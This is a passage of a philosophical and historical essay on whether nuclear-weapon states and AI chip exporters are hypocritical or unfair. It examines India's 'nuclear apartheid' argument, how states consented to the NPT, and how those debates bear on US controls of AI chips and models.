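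Philosophers also say that a critic can lack standing, meaning the right to make a criticism, even when the criticism is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame quotes G. A. Cohen, who wrote in 2006 that someone who replies "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" is disputing the critic's right to make the criticism, not its soundness. Cohen was discussing Israel's condemnation of Palestinian terrorism, and he thought the condemnation was out of place. He also held that critics can lose standing through complicity, for example by having ordered the act or supplied the means. By that reasoning, a government that sold a country its enrichment equipment would be poorly placed to condemn it for enriching.

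Philosophers give different reasons why hypocritical critics lose this right. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that anyone who blames others takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct. Hypocrites fail to do this and treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's, which denies that others are their equals. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of view against recent objections. Patrick Todd and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead argue that hypocrites lose the right because they are not committed to the norm they invoke. In practice, according to Ori Herstein, the target may ignore a hypocrite's demand without weighing its merits. Any reasons the target had to stop before the complaint still apply.

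Other philosophers, including Macalester Bell and Daniela Dover, doubt that hypocrites lose their standing at all. Asking "Who are you to talk?" is a convenient way to avoid an awkward question, and it is also easy to use against the person asking it. A later reply to Cohen, *Casting the first stone*, argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation because anger motivated his own.

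When a nuclear-armed state tells another to do without the bomb, whether it is being hypocritical depends on the norm it appeals to. If it calls nuclear weapons an abomination in anyone's hands, it condemns its own arsenal and is hypocritical on both Wallace's and Todd's accounts. If it says only that no more states should acquire them, it can keep its own without breaking that norm, though it would break it by helping an ally build a bomb. The charge of hypocrisy also applies if it tells others to honour the NPT while ignoring its own obligations under Article VI.

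Even when the charge succeeds, it disqualifies only the critic. Iran may be entitled to ignore a lecture from Washington, but its promise under Article II of the NPT and the danger to its neighbours are still reasons not to build a bomb. Any of the more than 180 NPT parties without nuclear weapons would have the standing to make the same criticism.

Ending hypocrisy would not necessarily bring disarmament. Brunero argues in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements* that morality forbids the combination of criticising others for something and doing it yourself, so a hypocrite can comply by giving up either the criticism or the conduct. In one of his examples, a writer who is taking a break snaps at a friend for doing the same, and only the scolding is wrong. A nuclear-weapon state could likewise end its hypocrisy by dropping its criticism of others while keeping its weapons. The unequal treatment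 would remain, so a critic who wants disarmament has to show that the arsenal is itself wrong or that keeping it breaks a promise.

Export controls raise a further difficulty, because refusing to sell something is an act that need not involve blame. Nili, in *Waving the Banner of Democracy* (2024), asks why a government's own failings should weaken its reasons to act. Unlawful force by its police at home, for example, hardly seems a reason to sell arms to a brutal dictatorship. Nili still gives the charge some weight, because a government that imposes sanctions for a regime's abuses may be claiming to be better than it is. That can count against the sanctions, though other reasons may outweigh it. The charge has less force against a supplier that withholds an item simply because it is dangerous, since that supplier makes no such claim.

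US officials mostly defended the chip controls by saying that the US should stay ahead in frontier AI, not that nobody should build it. That position invites the charge of entrenchment, but it is not hypocritical. Officials came closer to hypocrisy when they objected to AI surveillance by foreign governments, given the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance. The government might reply that it would respect rights that China ignores, and the charge would then depend on how similar the two countries' practices are.

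A company that warns of catastrophe from AI while racing to build it is a harder case. It might ask governments to forbid everyone, itself included, to train models above a certain size, but keep training them in the meantime. Wallace's objection hardly applies, because the company claims no exemption. Someone who thinks standing depends on commitment could still doubt its sincerity, since an offer to stop if everyone stops requires no sacrifice until a rule is close. If the company lobbies for a limit that restricts its rivals' models but not its own, it is a hypocrite on either account. Admitting this might not protect it from the charge. Nili observes that governments still face the charge after admitting their own failings, as US Secretary of State Antony Blinken did in 2021. Even so, the company could still be right about the danger.

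### Testing whether an argument carries over to AI

A better test than general similarity of whether a charge or reply about nuclear nonproliferation applies to AI is whether its factual premise is true of AI. Its moral premises, such as the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, do not change with the technology. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, and a few countries lead in both, but those similarities do not show that an argument about one applies to the other.

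The broken-bargain charge rests on a promise that the privileged states made in exchange for others' restraint. The NPT contains such promises in Articles IV and VI. The US made China no such promise when it restricted chip exports in 2022, so China cannot accuse it of breaking a bargain. China can still object that it had no say in the controls, because that charge does not require a promise.

Replies to these complaints must also be tested for whether they apply to AI. One defence of the NPT's inequality is that each additional nuclear-armed state makes catastrophe more likely. To use it for AI, a defender would have to show that the danger grows with the number of states or companies that have frontier models, and that controls can keep that number down. Either claim could be true without the other. The defence might also work for chip controls but fail for controls on published models,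 because nobody can recall published weights.

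## India's "nuclear apartheid" argument

India made the unequal-treatment charge before the NPT existed. In 1956 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to *India and the NPT* (Weiss 2010). When talks on the treaty began in 1965, the Indian delegate V. C. Trivedi compared the nuclear powers to a 17th-century emperor who was a drunkard but banned drinking. In 1967 Indian diplomats gave the charge its best-known name, "apartheid", though they did not at first use the word about the bomb.

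### Peaceful explosions, 1967

On 23 May 1967 an Indian delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, that "civil nuclear powers" could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi 2019) quotes the line and credits India with coining the term. The "civil nuclear powers" were countries like India, which had reactors and scientists but no weapons. They stood to lose the right to develop their own peaceful nuclear explosives, and the US offered to sell them the explosions as a service instead. That September the Indian delegate Trivedi complained of "a super-commercial monopoly".

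Sources disagree about who spoke in May. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, a brief for the Indian defence institute IDSA, names M. A. Husain, while Hamidi names Trivedi. The committee's records suggest it was Trivedi. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), from five weeks later, shows him speaking for India and does not list Husain in the delegation. Husain represented India the following year, and Kumar's footnote also covers a speech from February 1968, so Kumar probably credited both speeches to Husain.

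The Americans had the better argument about the explosives themselves. Their delegate, Adrian Fisher, had already told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that a state developing nuclear explosives for any purpose would inevitably acquire a weapons capability. Husain privately agreed, calling India's distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable" in a note of April 1968. India still described its 1974 test as peaceful. The economic loss from forgoing peaceful explosions also turned out to be small, because both superpowers eventually gave up on them.

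Despite what he had said in May about tolerating a weapons apartheid, Trivedi attacked the weapons rules too. His fullest statement is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He wanted every state to stop making nuclear weapons, with inspectors checking enrichment and reprocessing plants everywhere. The existing powers would keep their current weapons, and he admitted that this would only freeze the threat at its current level. The draft treaty, however, would have allowed them to keep making more. He saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", and he thought it unjustified to direct suspicion only at "the weak, the unarmed and the unpossessed". India was asking for all states to have the same duty, a more modest demand than equal arsenals.

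### Jaswant Singh's case for the 1998 tests

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, defended the tests to an American readership in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Jaswant Singh was an adviser to India's prime minister and a member of parliament for the governing party. His argument has four premises:

- Nuclear weapons make the states that have them more secure.
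- The five recognised nuclear-weapon states will keep theirs indefinitely.
- India has nuclear-armed neighbours and no ally to protect it.
- Nothing relevant distinguishes India from the five.

He concludes that India may have nuclear weapons too, and was therefore entitled to test them.

Singh takes the belief that nuclear weapons bring security from the five recognized nuclear powers and does not try to prove it. If deterrence works in the West, he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" That is a fair question to a Western official who praises deterrence at home and calls it reckless in Asia, but it doesn't challenge someone who doubts deterrence everywhere. Singh partly shares that doubt, since he also writes that abolishing nuclear weapons would make India safer.

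The aftermath of the tests does little to support Singh's argument. Pakistan's foreign minister declared that India's actions "will not go unanswered", according to a United Nations meeting summary (1998), and Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May. A year later the two countries were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir. India may have gained some protection against China, but it also gave Pakistan an occasion to display a weapon that offset India's larger army. Singh argued that the tests only exposed an existing danger, since Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist had confirmed in 1987 that the country had the bomb.

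Singh's claim that the five would keep their weapons indefinitely rests on the NPT's extension in 1995, which he thought had made their arsenals permanently legitimate. That legal reading is doubtful, because the parties extended the whole treaty, including the duty in Article VI to negotiate disarmament. Singh himself cites the International Court of Justice, which held unanimously in 1996 that states must pursue those negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. His prediction that the five would keep their weapons has nonetheless held for 28 years.

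Singh had a weaker case against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty could come into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it, and he called this coercion. But the clause imposed no duty on India and, if anything, let India block the treaty by staying out.

India faced real danger from its neighbours. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India had fought Pakistan several times. But Singh overstated how unusual India's position was when he wrote that no other country was "sandwiched between two nuclear weapons powers". Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and it declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992. Kazakhstan borders the same two powers and had returned its Soviet warheads to Russia by 1995. India could reply that, unlike Mongolia, it had fought wars with both its nuclear-armed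 neighbours, but its case would then depend on its own history rather than on a general right to equal security.

Singh was also wrong about who had protection. He described a zone from Vancouver to Vladivostok in which four nuclear powers extended their deterrent to everyone, with only Africa and southern Asia outside it. He called this inequality "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". But Ukraine was inside his zone, and nobody's deterrent stopped Russia from invading it. African governments, which he placed outside the zone, had signed a treaty in 1996 to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons. They evidently did not think that lacking a nuclear protector was reason enough to build a bomb.

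### Disarmament or a place in the club

Even if no relevant difference separates India from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that does not show that India may have the bomb, since disarming the five would also make them equal. Singh accepts this, and says India wants either disarmament for all or "equal security for the entire world". He then treats disarmament as unavailable and chooses equal security. But equal security through nuclear weapons would mean a bomb for every country that feels threatened. Singh acknowledges that Pakistan is now a nuclear-weapon state too, but much of his essay complains that it became one with Chinese help.

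Others have used the same phrase to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons. Tutu (2011) condemned "nuclear apartheid" and demanded a single standard of "zero" for all countries. South Africa's deputy foreign minister, Botes (2025), did the same in *The UN's 80-year struggle with nuclear weapons hypocrisy* and offered his own country as a model, which gave up the six warheads its apartheid government had built.

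Singh's essay also makes a second argument that is hard to reconcile with the first. He writes that India showed more restraint than any other country after 1974, would not use its weapons for aggression and was ready to promise never to use them first. These are reasons to trust India in particular. If they count, then states differ in relevant ways, and someone has to judge which ones are responsible enough. Hamidi reports that India later sought US recognition as a nuclear-weapon state and settled for being called a "responsible" one. Pakistan has also complained of nuclear apartheid while seeking the same recognition. Hamidi concludes that the phrase is about status and legitimacy rather than justice. That seems right about how these two governments used it, but it would be unfair to say the same of Tutu.

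Singh's question to the five nuclear-weapon states does not rebut criticism of India's tests from countries without nuclear weapons. Austria, a neutral country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, told the same United Nations meeting that it regretted the tests. It wanted India to accept a restraint that it had already accepted itself.

### Is the cut-off date arbitrary?

The NPT's dividing line is 1 January 1967, but any date between China's first test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. No other country carried out a first test in that period. The drafters' decision to give special status to countries that had already tested therefore mattered more than the date they chose.

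The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a bomb before 1967, so no other state can now qualify. Many fair rules also have arbitrary cutoffs, such as a voting age of 18 rather than 17 or 19, but everyone who lives long enough reaches voting age. Prasad (2026), writing for an Indian military think tank, still counts the treaty's definition as a persistent challenge to its legitimacy.

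Defenders can argue that a treaty against the spread of weapons has to close the list of nuclear-weapon states at some point, and that a future cutoff would have encouraged countries to test before it arrived. The chosen date was 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify. This is a good reason for setting the date in the past, but it does not explain why countries that had tested by then should be free to keep building weapons. Trivedi's proposal would also have needed a starting date, but it would have bound all countries equally from then on.

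India's strongest complaint about the treaty's cutoff date is that it penalised restraint. In 1960 Bhabha told the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that he could build a bomb in about a year. Nehru replied, "Well, don't do it until I tell you". The estimate was probably optimistic, since India's first test came 14 years later, but countries still got no credit under the treaty for holding back. Weiss thinks India's position was probably fixed once it was clear that the definition of a nuclear-weapon state would include China and exclude India.

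### The comparison with race

South African apartheid classified people by race, under a government that most of them could not vote for. The NPT's list of recognized nuclear-weapon states does not follow race, since it includes China and excludes Germany, Canada and Sweden. India could also stay outside the treaty, while black South Africans could not opt out of apartheid.

To explain why Indian diplomats chose the word "apartheid," Hamidi points to the Bandung Conference of 1955, where newly independent Asian and African governments condemned racial discrimination and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. The phrase "nuclear apartheid" combined the two causes.

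Race may still affect which nuclear-armed states people fear. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in 1999 that Western officials and commentators gave four main reasons for not trusting Third World countries with the bomb: they were too poor, deterrence between them would be unstable, their technical safeguards were inadequate, and their leaders were immature. He replied that the established nuclear powers had similar faults, including a long record of accidents and false alarms. His reply is a strong objection to the claim that India is too irrational to have the bomb, but a weaker one to the treaty, which has no test of rationality and excludes Sweden on the same terms as India.

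According to Hamidi, the political scientist Shampa Biswas raised a different worry in 2001, that the phrase "nuclear apartheid" appeals to the "democratic entitlements" of sovereign states while ignoring the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". Apartheid denied rights to people, whereas the NPT denies a weapon to governments, and citizens of a state that gets the weapon anyway do not vote on whether to use it. The comparison also suggests the wrong remedy to anyone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons. South Africa ended apartheid by giving everyone the vote, and the equivalent would be to give every state nuclear weapons.

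### What Indian officials wrote in 1968

India's critics often suspected that it was using its principles to hide a desire for its own bomb. In June 1967, ten days after China exploded its first hydrogen bomb, Trivedi said it was "not logical" to infer that a country opposed to a discriminatory treaty must want nuclear weapons, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. He was right about the logic, but Indian files from April 1968 show that his government's reasons were more mixed than its speeches suggested.

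Kumar describes a note that Husain wrote on 11 April 1968, after the government had decided not to sign, advising on how to present the refusal. He advised against proposing amendments, because that might imply India would sign if it got them. He also advised against dwelling on China's bomb, because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India more protection, and because it would give Indians who wanted a bomb another argument. Husain thought India would struggle to defend its complaint that the treaty let the five nuclear powers enlarge their arsenals, since most governments thought the treaty was about the spread of weapons to new states. He still advised India to keep making the complaint to "justify our decision not to sign NPT".

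A committee of senior officials softened some of this, and on 20 April the prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, wrote *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He told the delegation to neither overplay nor underplay the Chinese threat, and not to mention Pakistan. It should vote for any proposals to strengthen the disarmament terms and then explain that they did not go far enough ("it is safe to predict that they will not"). In June the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with India and 20 other states abstaining.

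Kumar concludes that India used idealism to disguise its pursuit of national interest. The files support much of this, but they do not show that officials disbelieved what they said in public. In a top-secret note, Haksar told the prime minister that the treaty discriminated by inspecting only non-nuclear states, and that signing it would create a false impression of progress. He also wrote that India had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", though it considered them "neither necessary nor desirable". He had less reason to pose in a secret note than in a speech. But Kumar notes that Haksar added the opening paragraphs to keep India's position consistent with its earlier policy, so they may not reflect what he privately believed.

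Even if the cynical reading is correct and India objected only because it wanted to stay out of the treaty, that motive would not make the treaty fairer. A tenant who reports a blocked fire exit only to get out of a lease is still reporting a real hazard. Romania's delegate made much the same complaint as Trivedi in September 1967, warning that without disarmament the treaty would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States". Romania signed the treaty anyway, so a wish to stay out cannot explain its objection.

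The motive does show that the nuclear powers could have gained little by answering the complaint. If India had already decided to refuse, a better disarmament clause would have made the treaty fairer without bringing India in. The files also give outsiders a reason to discount India's own explanation, because when a government has chosen which objections to voice, voicing one is poor evidence that it was the real reason.

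### Applying the argument to AI

Singh's argument applies only in part to AI. If American officials say that their country's security depends on leading in AI, an Indian official can ask why the same would not be true of India. But no treaty forbids India to build a frontier model, so India would not have to justify defying a rule if it built one. US controls can deny India only what the US and its partners supply, mainly chips and access to American models.

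Trivedi's older complaint about peaceful explosions fits better. The nuclear powers proposed to keep the technology and sell the service. Customers of an American AI company likewise pay for a model's answers without holding the model, and they can lose the service overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. The American reply of the 1960s is less convincing for AI. Every nuclear explosive is a potential bomb, but most uses of an AI model have nothing to do with weapons, so a government could restrict the dangerous uses and allow the rest. The reply is stronger for model weights and large computing clusters, because whoever holds those can remove a model's safeguards or train a new one.

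A rule that separates countries by alliance should be easier to defend than one that separates them by the date of their first nuclear test, which reveals nothing about how they behave now. Alliance membership might reveal something, if the allies have agreed to guard imported chips and punish anyone who resells them to an embargoed country. A government that gives those reasons can also tell other countries what they would have to do to qualify. The AI Diffusion Framework did not state such requirements, even for Poland, a NATO member that it put in the same tier as India.

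Sorting states by alliance also makes Singh's complaint stronger for AI than it was for the NPT. He objected to the difference between countries with a nuclear protector and countries without one, but that difference came from alliances, not from the NPT. The Diffusion Framework made it part of the rule by including Japan in the top tier but not India. According to Hamidi, Trivedi had insisted during the NPT talks that there could not be three categories of nations, with the allies of nuclear powers in one and non-aligned countries in another.

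A line drawn by nationality is harder to defend than either, at least when a government applies it to individuals. The June 2026 order applied regardless of what a foreign user meant to do with the model. States reserve some secrets for their own citizens, but they usually vet those citizens first, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public. The order was closer to apartheid than the NPT is, because it sorted people rather than states, mostly by a status they were born with. But it was still very different from apartheid, since citizenship is not race, permanent residents counted as insiders, and the people it excluded only lost a product for a short time.

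Another difference from the nuclear case is that exclusion from AI only delays a country's access to any particular ability. A state that gave up nuclear weapons in 1968 still lacks what it gave up then, because a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still destroy a city today. But a country that cannot get the best AI model this year may be able to build its equal in a few years, once chips and methods improve, without breaking any treaty.

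But a delay can become permanent if the rule always covers the newest models. Under a control on "the most advanced models," a country that is two years behind may stay two years behind however fast it improves. Whether that is unfair depends on the delay's purpose. A government might hold back a model that is good at hacking only until software companies have repaired the flaws it can find. A delay intended to keep one country ahead, which was one stated purpose of the Diffusion Framework, has no such end point.

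Countries also have a reason to hurry if they can still qualify for an exemption. After 1968, India could not gain the NPT's recognition as a nuclear-weapon state by testing. Governments negotiating an AI treaty may be tempted to repeat what the NPT's drafters did, letting those who already have models above a certain size keep them while forbidding everyone else to train more. Governments that remember how India's restraint left it without recognized status would then try to pass that size before the talks ended. Even a cutoff date set in the past would not prevent this if they saw it coming.

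A ceiling on the size of all models would avoid the race. The leaders would have to stop at the ceiling, and everyone behind could still build up to it, so the gap could close. A similar ceiling on nuclear weapons would not have made sense, because it would have allowed every state an arsenal. For AI, a ceiling would be reasonable only if models below it were safe enough for any country to have.

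## Whether the restricted states agreed to the rules

India could stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty binds only the states that join it. Defenders use the same fact to answer the charge that the restricted states had no voice in the rules. They argue that a government that chose to ratify a treaty cannot complain later that others wrote it. Nearly every state has joined. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* lists only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as outsiders.

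How well the restricted states' consent answers the double-standard charge depends on how their governments came to agree. Consent counts for little if the risks were hidden, as when a surgeon misleads a patient, or if it was given under threat of violence. Helping to write the terms matters less, as long as refusing is a real option. Few borrowers write their own loan agreements, but they can try another bank. The right to leave matters more the longer an agreement lasts, because a government that ratified in 1970 was also making promises for its successors.

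### The drafting of the treaty, 1965–68

Non-nuclear states had most influence at the start. Dhanapala (2010), in *The management of NPT diplomacy*, traces the treaty to a resolution that Ireland proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1961. In 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee drew up principles for the negotiation, and the Assembly adopted them as Resolution 2028 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. The treaty was to:

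- leave no loopholes through which nuclear weapons could spread
- balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers
- be a step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament
- contain workable provisions to make it effective
- leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions

Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation, writes in his history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the vote was easy because the eight had negotiated almost daily with both superpowers, which endorsed the text. Pakistan abstained and complained that the principles were so vague that they sounded like platitudes. It had a point, since a government could vote for a "balance" without saying what should be balanced against what.

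The superpowers then wrote the treaty. Every state had one vote in the Assembly, but the US and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts as two separate documents, apparently because the Soviet Union insisted on equality. India's delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the superpowers and their allies had been negotiating for about a year, while the non-aligned members had only just seen the full text. America's allies had more say than the non-aligned members. The US waited for NATO's approval that April before it went back to the Soviets, and it spent months on an inspection clause that would let the European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, keep its own inspectors.

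Other states still changed the draft. Mexico proposed an article on disarmament in September 1967, and *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) concludes from declassified US documents that Article VI, the treaty's disarmament article, would not exist without such pressure. Mexico's version required the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards a list of goals, which included ending the production of nuclear weapons and eliminating stockpiles. The final article puts the duty to negotiate on all parties and drops the list. Mexico also wanted sharing peaceful nuclear technology to be a "duty", but the superpowers would promise only to "facilitate" it. Mexico's article on regional nuclear-free zones survived. West Germany and Italy got the treaty's first term limited to 25 years, and Sweden secured the review conferences.

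Mexico proposed that help with peaceful nuclear explosions go through international bodies with "adequate representation" of non-nuclear states, according to *The Mexican Amendments*, a telegram from the U.S. Mission in Geneva. The idea was included in Article V, but Burr calls that article virtually a dead letter.

Mexico and its supporters got a disarmament article into the treaty, but the superpowers kept it weak, so the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, is half right to describe Article VI as "imposed" on the non-nuclear states. Other states could not alter the treaty's division into two classes. Shaker reports that the two chairmen refused every change to Articles I to III in early 1968. When Romania asked for inspections in nuclear-weapon states as well, American officials replied that the Soviets would not conclude a treaty on those terms, according to a declassified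 history released by the U.S. Department of State.

The superpowers also controlled the timetable. In 1966 the Assembly had called a conference of non-nuclear states for no later than July 1968, and its preparatory committee chose March. The US and the Soviet Union campaigned successfully to move it to late August, after the treaty opened for signature. According to the State Department history, they did so because opponents might have used the conference to promote demands that the two could not accept.

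The General Assembly voted 95 to 4 for the treaty in June 1968, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the main resistance had come unexpectedly from black African states. They resented the great powers' attitude over South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled, and almost all of them asked to postpone the decision until after the non-nuclear states had met. The superpowers instead offered late amendments, which the ministry considered "more apparent than real". The amendments still gave delegations under strong Soviet and American pressure a pretext to agree, and the African group split. France was hardly a neutral observer, since it had its own bomb and abstained.

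The UN General Assembly's 1968 vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind any state, and it is a poor guide to which states consented. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968) but have never joined. Argentina, Brazil and France abstained but joined in the 1990s.

### What governments knew, and whether they could refuse

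Governments that joined knew the main terms. The text plainly set out two classes of states, and the US did not hide how little it was promising on disarmament. In September 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk declined to promise Japan's foreign minister disarmament as "a legal requirement". American experts told Japanese officials that the treaty allowed research on uranium enrichment, but that the US would not disclose its own method. Some finer points were less clear. West Germany wanted Washington to confirm officially that the treaty would let a united Europe have nuclear weapons, a reading few would have guessed from Article II.

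States could refuse to sign, as India did, although Washington had expected India to sign once it was isolated. Refusing was harder for some states than for others. The French ministry thought West Germany could "hardly escape" joining, because the Soviet Union saw that as the main purpose of the treaty. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Moscow claimed a right under the UN Charter to intervene in West Germany by force. The claim was not a demand that the West Germans sign the treaty, but they were making their decision at a tense time. They signed in November 1969, after Moscow had given them some reassurance.

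Belgium, whose nuclear industry used American fuel, faced milder pressure. It asked whether supplies would continue if the inspection talks between Euratom and the IAEA failed. American officials considered mentioning the expected inspection agreement in a letter about fuel, then left it out because it might read as a condition. They avoided an open threat, but Belgium relied mainly on one supplier and could still fear losing its fuel if the talks failed.

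States with no nuclear industry had little to lose by joining the treaty or by staying out. The French ministry noted that the 62 countries that had signed by 10 July 1968 included none of the non-nuclear states capable of building a bomb soon, so the first to agree were those with the least to give up. States later had more to lose by refusing. In 1968 a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor if it accepted inspection of that reactor, but from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required inspection of the buyer's whole nuclear programme. States were still free to refuse the treaty, but this rule, which buyers had never accepted, gave them a reason to join.

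Still, most members did not join under duress. Matthew Harries, in a 2015 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, calls the division between the two classes inherently unjust, but says the further spread of nuclear weapons would threaten most countries' interests far more than that division does. A government can freely accept an unjust arrangement because having none would be worse. It then can't complain that it had no say, but it can still complain that it is treated unequally.

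### The extension of 1995

When the treaty's first term ended in 1995, its members had a second chance to consent. They could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not let it lapse, and the majority's decision would bind the minority. Every member had accepted this procedure when it joined, however, and could still withdraw.

The US campaigned hard for an indefinite extension of the Nonproliferation Treaty. *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (Graham and Shaw 1998) describes a worldwide effort to bring every member into a coalition for extension without conditions. South Africa first proposed a 25-year extension but changed its position after high-level US lobbying. According to Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, Miguel Marín Bosch, a Mexican critic of US policy, was "marginalized under U.S. pressure". The non-aligned states ran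 no comparable campaign. Thomas Graham, who led the US effort, concedes that India was right "in some senses" about a double standard.

Delegates also disagreed about how to vote. Most non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, and the Western group wanted an open one. A secret ballot would have let a small country oppose Washington without Washington knowing, so the dispute suggests that some governments feared reprisals. Dhanapala interviewed the delegations that had not declared a preference, concluded that a majority already supported indefinite extension, and proposed that the conference record that majority instead of voting. Some non-aligned members refused to call this "a consensus", so he dropped the word. According to the Acronym Institute, 174 parties then adopted the whole package without a vote.

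That makes the strength of their consent hard to measure, because nobody knows how many would have chosen a fixed term in private. The evidence that a majority existed comes largely from Dhanapala, who had reason to present his own formula as a success. But he is frank about its weaknesses. He chose the group that drafted the other two decisions in the package, calls its composition arbitrary, and admits that some excluded delegations resented it.

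In return, members got a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and other Arab states had objected to Israel remaining outside the treaty. Negotiators took up the resolution very late, and it almost failed because they had not consulted Iran. It did not name Israel, which had no obligation to comply because it had not joined the treaty. The Arab states thus accepted a permanent commitment in return for a statement of aims that depended on Israel.

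According to Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017), some members now feel "buyer's remorse" because they think they gave up their leverage over the nuclear-weapon states. Their regret does not undo their consent to the permanent extension in 1995, and they could see then what it meant. But the treaty will not come up for renewal again, so a dissatisfied member can end its obligations only by withdrawing.

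### North Korea and the right to leave

Only North Korea has tried to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Dhanapala, the US introduced the withdrawal clause, and Egypt, Burma, Brazil and Nigeria influenced its wording. The drafters were thinking mainly of states that would leave because others had broken the rules.

North Korea left the Nonproliferation Treaty while it was breaking the treaty's rules. The IAEA's board had found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement in 1993, and did so again in February 2003, a month after North Korea announced its withdrawal. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty.

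The Security Council's order that North Korea rejoin the Nonproliferation Treaty is hard to reconcile with the treaty's right of withdrawal. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, after a nuclear test, against a government that had violated the treaty while a member, and leaving does not excuse earlier violations. A fairer test of the right to leave would be a state that kept the rules, gave full notice and then withdrew, but no state has done this.

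Other members have good reason to make leaving difficult. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes a State Department analyst's 1968 warning that a state could come close to building a bomb while complying with the treaty, then withdraw and finish it quickly. If leaving is easier, staying is better evidence that a state consents, but the treaty protects its neighbours less.

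### Declining to sell

Buyers' consent to the NPT doesn't justify supplier rules they never accepted. The usual defence is that a seller doesn't need the buyer's consent. A locksmith doesn't need strangers' approval to refuse to sell them lockpicks, and they are no worse off than if the shop had never opened. By the same reasoning, the US may refuse to export its chips.

This defence has limits. A seller who has promised to supply is no longer free to refuse without a reason, and the nuclear suppliers that belong to the NPT promised in Article IV to facilitate exchanges of equipment. The US made no such promise about AI chips. A customer who has planned around a supply is also worse off when it stops than if it had never begun. Belgium worried about this in 1968, and foreign users of Fable 5 experienced it in June 2026. Those users had a strong claim to notice, though receiving notice is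 not the same as agreeing to the cutoff. The defence is weakest when all the sellers refuse together, or when one country's companies dominate the market, as American chip designers do, since the buyer then has no one else to buy from.

Even a buyer in that position is entitled only to be heard. If restrictions required the buyer's consent, no government could withhold anything dangerous from anyone who wanted it.

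### Other countries' goods and people

A country's right to keep its own goods does not cover everything that US controls do, because they also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. When the controls stop a factory in Taiwan from selling to a Chinese customer, the US is blocking someone else's sale.

American officials could reply that they are enforcing terms of sale, since the factory uses American tools and software and a seller may attach conditions to those. This is a fair answer if the factory's owners knew the conditions when they bought the tools, but a poor one if Washington added them later, because the owners then obey only for fear of losing future supplies.

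The rule of November 2026 on rented computing power raises the same problem. A Malaysian company that already owns advanced chips may need an American licence before it rents more than a certain amount of their computing power to Chinese customers. A seller may refuse to sell a product, but has a much weaker claim to restrict how the buyer uses it after the sale. Companies that buy chips now can read the rule first, but those already serving Chinese customers had no chance to do so before they bought theirs.

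Nuclear suppliers handle consent better. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for formal assurances from the buyer's government before delivery, including assurances about resale, so the conditions that apply after delivery rest on a promise by the receiving state. The AI Diffusion Framework similarly offered larger chip quotas to governments that signed an agreement with the US. A government that declined still got the ordinary quota, so it had a tolerable alternative to signing.

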